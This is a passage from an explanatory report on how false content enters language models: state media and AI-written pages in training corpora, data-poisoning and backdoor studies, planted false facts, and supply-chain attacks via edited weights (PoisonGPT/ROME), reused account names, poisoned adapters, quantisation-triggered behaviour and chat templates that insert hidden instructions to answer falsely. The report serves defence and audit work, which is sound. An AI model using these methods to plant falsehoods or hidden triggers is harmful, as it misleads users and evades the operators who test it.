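Misleading text written only for human readers can also enter a training corpus. State media are the best-documented case. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, with newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and with articles from an official news app. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

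Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Blocking those sites would leave most of the text in the corpus, because other pages had copied it or drawn on the same script.

Matching text may still be true, since a scripted article can accurately report that a meeting took place. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable a model's answers were to the Chinese government, not how accurate they were. They gave Llama 2 13B, an open model, extra pretraining on scripted articles and asked it about Chinese politics. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled articles on similar events had a weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

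Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text, and the new articles came in one concentrated batch, so the test may exaggerate the effect they would have in a full training corpus. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. That fits the explanation, but outsiders can't inspect those models' training data to confirm it.

The share of state media in training data varies greatly between languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for the websites of state outlets, among which they counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These sites supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, nearly 60% of the state media pages came from government-controlled outlets. A model learning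 Uyghur has few other sources to learn from, much as a chatbot has few pages to retrieve in a data void.

Government-controlled outlets made up 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking crawlers, not from a surge in controlled media. Li and colleagues classified outlets in every year using 2025 labels. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Their method counts only pages on the outlets' own websites, so it probably misses many of the copies that Waight and colleagues found elsewhere.

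### Retracted papers and AI-written pages

Scientific papers can also bring false claims into training data, and journals sometimes retract them because of errors or fraud. The *Olmo 3* team collected 238 million academic PDFs and kept 108 million after removing duplicates, private information and poorly formatted files. The steps they list do not include a check for retractions. A copy saved before the journal retracted the paper would carry no warning, and a filter would be unlikely to reject its clear, formal prose.

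In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models, without web access, about 161 prominent retracted articles. Given the title and abstract, the models classified the article as not retracted in 82–88% of cases. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. They made only 28 false claims of retraction in a comparison set of 34,070 valid articles. The models may treat a paper as sound unless they have learned otherwise. The test suggests that they can't be relied on to leave withdrawn findings out of their answers, though it does not show whether they would repeat those findings or which papers were in their training data.

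AI-written pages make up a growing share of the web, where developers collect training text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million Common Crawl pages and estimated that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. They used two detectors and corrected for their known errors. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and personal pages.

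These figures count AI-written text whether or not it is accurate, so a correct article that a chatbot has polished counts the same as invented medical advice. But when someone publishes a model's hallucination, a developer may collect it as an ordinary web page, and a later model can then repeat the error from its training data. Quality filters trained on chatbot conversations, like the one for Olmo 3, may even favour such pages, though this would need testing. A developer could avoid nearly all AI-written text by using only web snapshots from before 2022, but the model would then learn outdated facts, such as the old passport fee.

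## What false training documents do to a model's answers

A false document that passes a developer's filters joins billions of others in the training corpus. Its effect on the model's answers depends largely on how many of the others cover the same subject and what they say about it.

### How repetition changes the probabilities

Suppose a corpus completes the sentence "Renewing a passport costs" with the correct fee, 95, in n₁ places and with a false one, 120, in n₂ places. If the model gives 120 the probability p and 95 the probability 1 − p, these sentences contribute the following to the training loss:

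L = −n₂ log p − n₁ log(1 − p)

Each false statement pushes the model's score for 120 up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each true one pushes it down by an amount proportional to p. The pushes cancel out, and the loss is lowest, when

p = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

With 900 true statements and 100 false ones, the false answer, 120, has a probability of 10%. A system that always picks the most probable answer will reply with the true one, 95, unless the false statements outnumber the true ones. A system that picks answers at random according to their probabilities will reply 120 about one time in ten.

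The formula treats all statements alike, but real training does not. A model can learn that forum posts and official pages give different fees, and text it sees late in training may affect its answers more than text it sees earlier.

Researchers usually measure the result by comparing two fixed answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, use the difference between their log probabilities:

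ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A negative value means that the model prefers the false answer. Papers often call this preference a belief, but it is only a ranking of two candidates. If a model gives 95 a probability of 0.02 and 120 a probability of 0.03, ΔLL is −0.41 and the model counts as holding the false belief, although it would usually write something else entirely. Long answers also tend to score lower, because every extra token lowers the total. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, reduce that problem by averaging over the tokens. With T and F as the average log probabilities of the true and false answers,

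preference for the false answer = exp(F) / [exp(T) + exp(F)]

and the model fails the test if the result is above 50%.

### What 250 documents can do

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

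Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor at every model size, but 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the corpus. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

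This was a backdoor, however, not a false belief about a fact. The trigger occurred only in the poisoned documents, so adding clean documents did not teach the model to respond to it differently. Clean documents do contradict a false passport fee. If 10,000 documents give the fee as 95 and an attacker adds 250 that give it as 120, the false share is 2.4%. If the developer then collects ten times as much text, with ten times as many true statements of the fee, the false share falls to 0.25%.

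The result should carry over better to claims that few documents mention. Adding 250 false documents to five true ones makes 98% of the total false, and adding them to 50 makes 83% false. So a fixed number of false documents may be enough to plant a falsehood in a data void, even as training corpora grow. This inference rests on the frequency formula, because the experiments did not test factual claims.

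It is also unclear how long such a backdoor lasts. In a second test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

### False comparisons and medical falsehoods

An earlier experiment did follow false statements through to a finished chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. One set of poisoned texts consisted of short conversations in which an assistant gave planted answers to 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The factual answers were always wrong, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The researchers then fine-tuned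 the models on good answers and on human preferences between answers.

The finished models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did. This was true for both facts and products, and on questions held back from training. One model's reply to a user was that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about the subject could get the false answer.

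The dose was large, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. They had written only 40 training questions for each comparison, so each question must have appeared hundreds of times. They also tested a dose of 0.001%, but only for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish. When Graf and colleagues tried that smaller dose on brand preferences in 2026, instruction tuning removed most of the shift.

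In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Training on even a small amount of it produced models that could endanger patients, according to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Tian and Rizoiu add that clinicians judged the harm in the generated passages without knowing which model had written them.

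One safeguard from this work is to check a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, an article on the study, describes this as a way to verify output independently. In this kind of check, software turns a sentence such as "drug A treats disease B" into a triple and looks for it in the graph. The check works the same way whether a claim came from poisoned data, a bad passage or a hallucination, and it doesn't require retraining the model. But it may flag a recent finding that the graph lacks, and it can't assess advice that can't be expressed as a simple relation.

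### False statements in a model update

Developers often bring a finished model up to date by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Churina and colleagues studied the effect of false statements at this stage, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 established facts and paired each with a plausible falsehood, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They wrote both versions up as news, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other kinds of text, and varied the share of false versions.

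| False share of the new text | Answers giving the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports more than 55% for the whole range from 50% upwards, but the detailed results don't support that at the lower end. Another 25–35% of answers gave neither version. Excluding those, the falsehood accounts for about 10% of answers in the first row and 43% in the second, which is close to the share of false text. This agreement is only rough evidence for the frequency formula, because the formula predicts the probability of one answer, not the share of questions a model gets wrong.

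More false text mostly turned correct answers into false ones, while the share of unclear answers stayed about the same. Users would therefore not see growing hesitation as a warning. Preferences tended to stay level for a long stretch of training and then change quickly. The change may look quick partly because of the measure, since a ΔLL that drifts slowly from 1 to −1 changes its label at a single moment. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but more of the answers that replaced them were unclear.

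The new text contained nothing except statements about the chosen facts. A real update would mix them with text on every other subject.

### Forty thousand documents about one claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts in a language model as a possible tool for safety research. The 24 false claims ranged from invented recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mixture of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

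Models typically began giving the false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that their recent training had been false and asked them to reason from first principles, the share of false answers fell only slightly for most claims. The models also continued to assert most of the claims after arguing with a second model over four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before the answer made almost no difference.

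Training on false documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The higher the probability a model assigned to a false answer before training, the better the training tended to work. This fits the idea that false documents compete with what the model learned earlier.

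The makeup of the documents mattered too:

- Consistent documents that stated the claim directly worked better than vague or contradictory ones.
- Replacing invented institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference, so a planted document may not need a respectable source.
- For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing more.
- Greater variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it made models use the claim much more often in tasks only indirectly related to it.

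A false claim was easier to correct when it came from the prompt than when it came from training. Models given a persuasive false prompt used the claim in their work but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports that even a model specially trained to accept facts from its prompt held to them less firmly under challenge than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. A user who doubts an answer may therefore have a better chance of correcting an assistant if the falsehood came from a retrieved document than if the model learned it in training.

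### A false capital in a guessing game

Tian and Rizoiu (October 2026) asked whether a model's answer to a direct question about a fact predicts its decisions that depend on that fact. They further trained eight models on short statements about capital cities. For each target country, they added 1,000 statements with a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A control version of each model received 1,000 true statements in the same positions.

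The test of the direct answer used unfinished sentences about each country and compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals. The decision test was a game with eight city cards, one for the true capital, one for the false capital and six for other cities. A program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, with a different four each time. The program then picked the card that best fit the answers. It always used the same rule, so its pick could change only if the model's answers changed.

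Any two of the cities differ on exactly four of the seven questions. A single wrong answer is therefore not enough for Berlin to beat Paris. At least three of those four answers must point to Berlin, or two if a tie-break favours Berlin.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False card picked, control → false training | Right card picked, control → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
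| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

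In direct tests, models trained on the false documents gave the false capital 95.8–100% of the time, but their false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game tolerates single errors, which explains only part of the gap. Even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest of these models favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for models with truthful training.

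The wording of the training text probably matters too. Tian and Rizoiu used only five sentence patterns, which closely resembled the direct test but not the game. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents, and their models did apply the false claims in other tasks. Both results make sense if a model trained on one repeated sentence mainly learns to complete that sentence, while a model trained on varied documents also learns to use the claim.

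Training on false documents also caused errors other than choosing the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, the best match can be a third city, so an error that looks random may still come from the planted claim.

A model can also pass the direct test and decide wrongly. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. Their training text also contained 465 true statements about each capital, so the false share was 52%, close to the formula's tipping point. The countries where the smallest model passed accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which it switched from the right card to the false one. In those countries, its average preference for the false capital had risen from almost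 zero to about 46%, which counts as a pass because the pass mark is 50%.

### Arson arrests in the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people over bushfires, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson. The researchers trained a small model on passages from these posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The model is listed as Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix but as Qwen3.5 in the main text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a much lower share than in the game.

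They then gave each of three separately trained models per condition 12 requests for summaries, opinions or news briefings, ten of which did not mention arson. Arson arrests were stated as fact in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 after corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The count for each model trained on the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12, so the exact rate is uncertain, but each model's count was higher than its controls'.

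Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others spoke of 13 or 133 arrests, so an auditor who searched for the original figure would have missed more than half of them. A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately:

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, alleged charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people, arson arrests | 58.3% | 0% |
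| 183 people, alleged charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people, arson arrests | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The false story came from the wording, regardless of which number appeared with it. The percentages are rough because each row has 12 answers, but the two effects are clearly separate.

The study also tested decisions that depended on whether a model's figure for the number of people charged exceeded 50 or 100. Models trained on the false posts got 86 of 96 such decisions wrong, even though they had nearly stopped giving 183 by then. Models trained on neutral text got 68 wrong, often because they gave a made-up figure of 133. Many of the errors therefore came from the models' lack of information about the event, and the false posts added more.

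### Correcting the model

Further training without the false documents may not remove the false answers. In one test, Tian and Rizoiu gave poisoned Qwen models 2,048 more training updates on text that did not mention the affected countries. The models began their answers with the false city for 121 of 165 prompts before this training and 146 afterwards.

Training on true statements worked much better on direct questions than in the game. The main correction study used Qwen2.5-1.5B models that had first been trained on data in which false statements replaced all the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons, but in the game they picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that received the same correction without earlier false training scored 88.4% in the game.

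Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. Before the correction, however, the poisoned models had picked the right card on 81–94% of boards, so their decisions became much less accurate during the correction. The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct, and did badly even on questions that had the same answer for both capitals. This looks more like damage to the model's ability to answer such questions than like a false belief that survived.

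The collapse also depended on how the model had been poisoned. When the false statements had been added to the true ones without replacing them, corrected models preferred the true capital 98.8% of the time and picked the right card on 82.7% of boards, down from 88.8% before correction. Real poisoning is more like this version, because an attacker who plants a false page seldom removes the accurate ones. The severe result comes from three runs of one small model. Corrected Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy in the game even without earlier false training, so their losses can't be attributed to the falsehoods.

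A developer who corrects a fact should test both the fact and tasks that use it. An operator who can't retrain the model can at least mask the error by putting accurate information in the prompt. When Tian and Rizoiu gave the bushfire models the correct legal categories, none of the 12 answers included a claim of arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### Why standard benchmarks miss the change

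A general benchmark covers thousands of facts, and a planted falsehood may affect only one. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, has 14,042 questions. A falsehood that caused a model to miss ten of them would lower its score by 0.07 percentage points, too little to notice among the ordinary differences between training runs.

Further training can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to false content. After training on false statements about capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU than the original model. The same amount of truthful training lowered the score almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could be due to chance. Without this comparison, a developer might have blamed the false statements for the whole drop or dismissed it as a normal effect of an update.

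The scores of Churina and colleagues' models fell sharply on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but mostly stayed level on TruthfulQA, which was designed to catch common misconceptions. TruthfulQA covers a fixed set of errors, so it can miss a new falsehood that resembles none of them. Benchmarks also miss backdoors. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models to produce gibberish when given a trigger, but without the trigger the models wrote as normally as unpoisoned ones.

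Developers can run more sensitive tests by tracking how the gap between true and false answers changes between versions of a model, and by asking the model for briefings and decisions as well as facts. But these tests require a list of claims to check, and developers seldom know which claim an attacker has chosen.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest model had 70 billion. Model size had no consistent effect. Slocum and colleagues found that planted claims persisted as well or better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted preference during instruction tuning. In the guessing game, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was less affected than the smallest one, but Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, was affected more than most models.

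The amount and timing of the false text are a bigger obstacle to applying the results. In continued training, the false text comes last and is concentrated. It made up about 35% of the tokens in the capitals experiment and half the documents in Slocum and colleagues' mixture. In a frontier model's pretraining, a few planted documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens, then followed by more clean text and extensive fine-tuning. The continued-training results therefore apply best to companies that adapt an existing model to their own small document collection, where a few hundred bad documents can be a large share.

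Zhang and colleagues came closer to real pretraining, but trained for only 5% as long as the full run they imitated. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, their poisoning rate of 0.1% would mean 10 billion tokens, or about 20 million documents of 500 tokens each. An attacker could hardly place that many unnoticed. The five million tokens that were enough for many of Slocum and colleagues' claims would be only 0.00005% of the same corpus. Neither experiment shows that such a small share would work in pretraining. It seems most likely to work for obscure claims and least likely to work against facts that thousands of pages state correctly.

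Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and measure how many survive. Developers could also plant invented facts about subjects of varying obscurity to estimate directly how many documents it takes for a false claim to affect a full-scale model's answers.

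## Altered models, adapters and datasets from third parties

A company can check its own documents carefully and still give customers false answers, because other people made most of the parts of its AI product. Suppose a travel agency wants a chatbot for questions about passports and visas. It downloads an open model from Hugging Face, a model hub where developers share models and datasets. It adds a small adapter file for customer service, picks a compressed version of the model that runs on a cheap computer, and buys a dataset of sample answers for fine-tuning. Anyone who supplied one of these parts could have changed the passport fee the chatbot gives.

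### The parts and who can change them

The small file is an adapter. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights alone and adds a correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B is a table with only r columns and A a table with only r rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million weights and the adapter 131,072, less than 1% as many. Adapters are therefore cheap to train and share. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them, and users often deploy one after little more than a quick check, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

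Developers can also add the correction to the base model permanently, or combine several adapters or models, and publish the result as a new model. The publisher of such a merged model may not know everyone who contributed to it.

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, the software divides a weight w by a scale s and rounds the result to a whole number, then multiplies by s again when the model runs:

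Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

With s at 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At four bits per weight, the whole number can take only 16 values. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the compressing to volunteers. The usual format for compressed models, GGUF, stores the weights, the model's settings and its chat template in one file. The chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation in the form the model learned in training.

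| Part | Who usually supplies it | What the supplier can change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A laboratory or company | Anything the model learned |
| Adapter | A small company or a volunteer | Answers on any subject, without altering the base model's file |
| Merged model | A hobbyist or small company | The choice of ingredients, including any hidden behaviour in them |
| Compressed version | A volunteer | The weights and everything packed with them |
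| Chat template | Whoever packaged the file | Instructions that the user never sees |
| Fine-tuning dataset | A data company or its contractors | The answers that the model learns to imitate |

### PoisonGPT

The best-known demonstration of an altered model appeared in *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 article by Huynh and Hardouin for the company Mithril Security. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and imagined a school downloading it for a history chatbot. The chatbot would give the false answer to a student who asked who first set foot on the moon, but the edited model answered another question correctly.

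The false name was the weaker part of the attack. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged that it relied on a user's mistake, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the group's real account. They were more worried that the edited model would probably pass if a hub tested models before accepting them. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, the only benchmark they reported, differed from the original model's by 0.1%.

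That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic language, so it would not reveal false facts even if the edit had introduced hundreds of them. Mithril was also developing a tool to prove where models come from, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

Hugging Face disabled the model's page after Mithril revealed what it had done. In a press report copied in the AI Incident Database, Huynh said that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload. He called the model an educational example with little impact, because it was not very powerful and otherwise essentially the same as the original.

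### How an edit changes one fact

PoisonGPT was made using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave it a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled its internal representation of the subject so that it would probably fail to answer "Seattle", and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring certain states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, did the most to bring back the right answer.

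This suggested that a middle layer works like a lookup table. The subject produces a list of numbers k, the key, and the layer multiplies it by a weight table W to produce another list v, the value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To plant a fact, ROME computes the subject's key k₀ and searches for a value v₀ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that the key leads to the new value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

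W′ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀) (C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

C is a table estimated from Wikipedia text that records which keys commonly occur. Multiplying W′ by k₀ gives exactly v₀. For any other key k, the layer's output moves by the same amount multiplied by

share = (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

If we ignore C and assume all keys have the same length, this share is the cosine between the two keys. The edit doesn't affect a subject whose key is at right angles to the edited one, but it can affect similar subjects. A subject whose key has a cosine of 0.6 with the edited key, for example, gets 60% of the change.

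In 2,000 tests on GPT-J, the edited model rated the false answer above the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. For neighbouring subjects that shared the original answer, it rated the true answer higher 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before the edit. Huynh and Hardouin's claim that an edited model works accurately on every prompt except the target is slightly inconsistent with these figures.

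### Why a benchmark does not notice

An edited fact, like a falsehood learned from training documents, barely changes a benchmark score. The benchmark may not include a question about it. If the benchmark tests 10,000 facts chosen at random from the ten million a model might contain, the chance that the edited one is among them is 0.1%.

Even if the question is there, one more wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points. For a model that gets about 70% right, the random error in the score is

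√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) = 0.0046

or 0.46 points, 46 times as much. The spillover doesn't help much either. If 20 of the questions concerned neighbouring subjects and the model's accuracy on them fell by 4.1 points, as in the GPT-J tests, it would lose less than one further answer.

Random questions are a poor measure of the damage done by editing a model. When Meng and colleagues edited the smaller GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On a second test, with neighbouring subjects, the share of cases in which the model preferred the truth fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

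Someone who has the original model can detect tampering better by comparing the two models' answers one by one, which makes a single changed answer easy to spot. But the test still has to include the affected question, and the comparison is less useful for a fine-tuned or compressed model, because many of its answers will have changed without any tampering.

### Abandoned account names

An attacker who can get a real model's name can use it for a false model instead of relying on a misspelling. Developers usually load a model from Hugging Face by its author and name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the invented example "DentalAI/toothfAIry". If DentalAI deletes its account, anybody can register the account name again and upload a different model at the same address. Software that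 loads the model by its old name then downloads the new one.

The risk is harder to notice if the company moved its models to another account before it closed the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the code keeps working and no one has a reason to update it. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the code loads the attacker's model instead.

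Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and in thousands of open-source projects. They registered some of the names and uploaded models containing a program that gave them remote access to machines on both cloud services. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment.

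Saraf and Balassiano's models delivered code rather than false answers. An edited model like PoisonGPT could reach users the same way, and a scanner that looks for malicious programs would find nothing in it. Developers can protect themselves by specifying a model's exact revision (its commit) as well as its name. If the attacker's copy lacks that revision, the download should fail instead of fetching the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano also advise keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage.

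### Poisoned adapters and fine-tuning data

An attacker can train an adapter that does its advertised job but gives a chosen answer when a trigger appears. *The Philosopher's Stone* (2023) demonstrated this with adapters for models of up to 33 billion weights, and some of these adapters produced targeted misinformation. One method trained the adapter on specially prepared data. Another fused a malicious adapter with a useful one, so the attacker did not need a dataset for the useful task.

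Merging can spread such behaviour to people who never downloaded the original adapter. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which merged adapters kept both the backdoor and the useful skill. Li (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, built adapters for image generators that could insert propaganda into pictures. The attack still succeeded almost every time after users had remixed the adapter more than five times.

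An adapter can also contain a backdoor that its author doesn't know about. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* planted backdoors by poisoning the training data, and a data supplier or a careless contractor's source could do the same. Training data can also introduce ordinary errors, which need no trigger. If a supplier copied its sample answers from the passport office's website before the fee rose from 80 to 95, fine-tuning on them trains the chatbot to give the old fee.

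### Models that change when compressed

An attacker can use the rounding that compresses a model to hide a behaviour from tests of the full-precision version. With a scale of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2, so many different full-precision models compress to the same small one. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then retrains it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same number. The published model passes its tests, and the bad behaviour returns when someone compresses it.

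GGUF's most popular compression methods are harder to exploit, because they choose the scale for a whole block of weights together and the attacker can't calculate the exact ranges. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the ranges from the rounding error of each weight. They tested three models with nine GGUF settings. In the test that planted chosen content in the model's responses, they reported a gap of 85 percentage points between the compressed and full-precision versions. The content need not be false, but the method would work the same way for a false statement. The volunteer who compresses the model doesn't know about the attack.

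A malicious adapter can have a similar effect on a base model that the attacker has not altered. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters to respond to the small differences that rounding leaves in the base model's weights when the model is compressed. One adapter, for the model Mistral-7B, labelled the tone of financial text as positive, negative or neutral. At full precision, it labelled negative text neutral in 1.3% of cases. After compression by any of five common methods, it did so in 94–100%.

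The attackers had used those five methods in training. With other settings for three of them, the rate ranged from 39% to nearly 100%, and with three compression tools they had not used in training, it was 40–78%. With milder, 8-bit compression, it was only 16%. Merging the adapter into the base model before compressing reduced the average from 99% to 43%. The attackers therefore don't need to guess the victim's exact set-up, but some set-ups weaken the attack considerably.

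Compression can also do damage by itself. Under two of the five methods, the F1 score of the ordinary, unaltered adapter fell from about 96% to 79%. A test therefore has to look at which answers changed as well as at the overall score. Li and colleagues propose comparing the model before and after compression on each group of inputs:

H = answers that were acceptable before and wrong after / all test inputs in the group

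Suppose compression makes 12 of 200 right answers on negative texts wrong and corrects five wrong ones. The net loss is 3.5%, but H is 6% because it counts new errors without subtracting corrections. The operator rejects the combination if H exceeds a limit set in advance, and repeats the test whenever the compression settings change. The test should work well for a classifier with three possible labels. For a chatbot, it has the same weakness as a benchmark, because it can miss a planted claim if the test inputs don't include the claim's subject.

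An operator who finds such a behaviour may be able to remove it. The full-precision model still behaves properly, so *ReQOR* (2026) uses that model's internal computations as a reference for repairing the compressed one.

### Altered chat templates

Fogel and colleagues changed a model's answers without altering its weights. They added fewer than ten lines to its chat template, which runs every time somebody sends a message. If the message contained the words "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers in a confident tone. Otherwise, the model received exactly the same input as it would have from the original template.

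The tests covered 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, each asked 500 factual questions. With the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, accuracy hardly changed. One model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. The attack worked because the models followed instructions well, and the results were about the same in four different programs for running them. A second template contained an instruction to include a chosen web address as a helpful reference. On average, about 90% of the answers included the link, which a reader would take for a genuine source.

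The instruction in the first test made the model answer every question incorrectly. An attacker would probably prefer an instruction limited to one subject, such as telling the model to give a false passport fee and a link to a payment page, because it would be harder to notice. Fogel and colleagues did not report testing this.

The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. Filters that check users' messages for injected commands don't help, because the template adds its instruction after the user has sent a harmless message. But unlike weights, a template is readable text, so anyone can compare it with the one the model's developer published. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files with only 3,130 different templates, so a hub could plausibly review every template.

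### Demonstrations and real incidents

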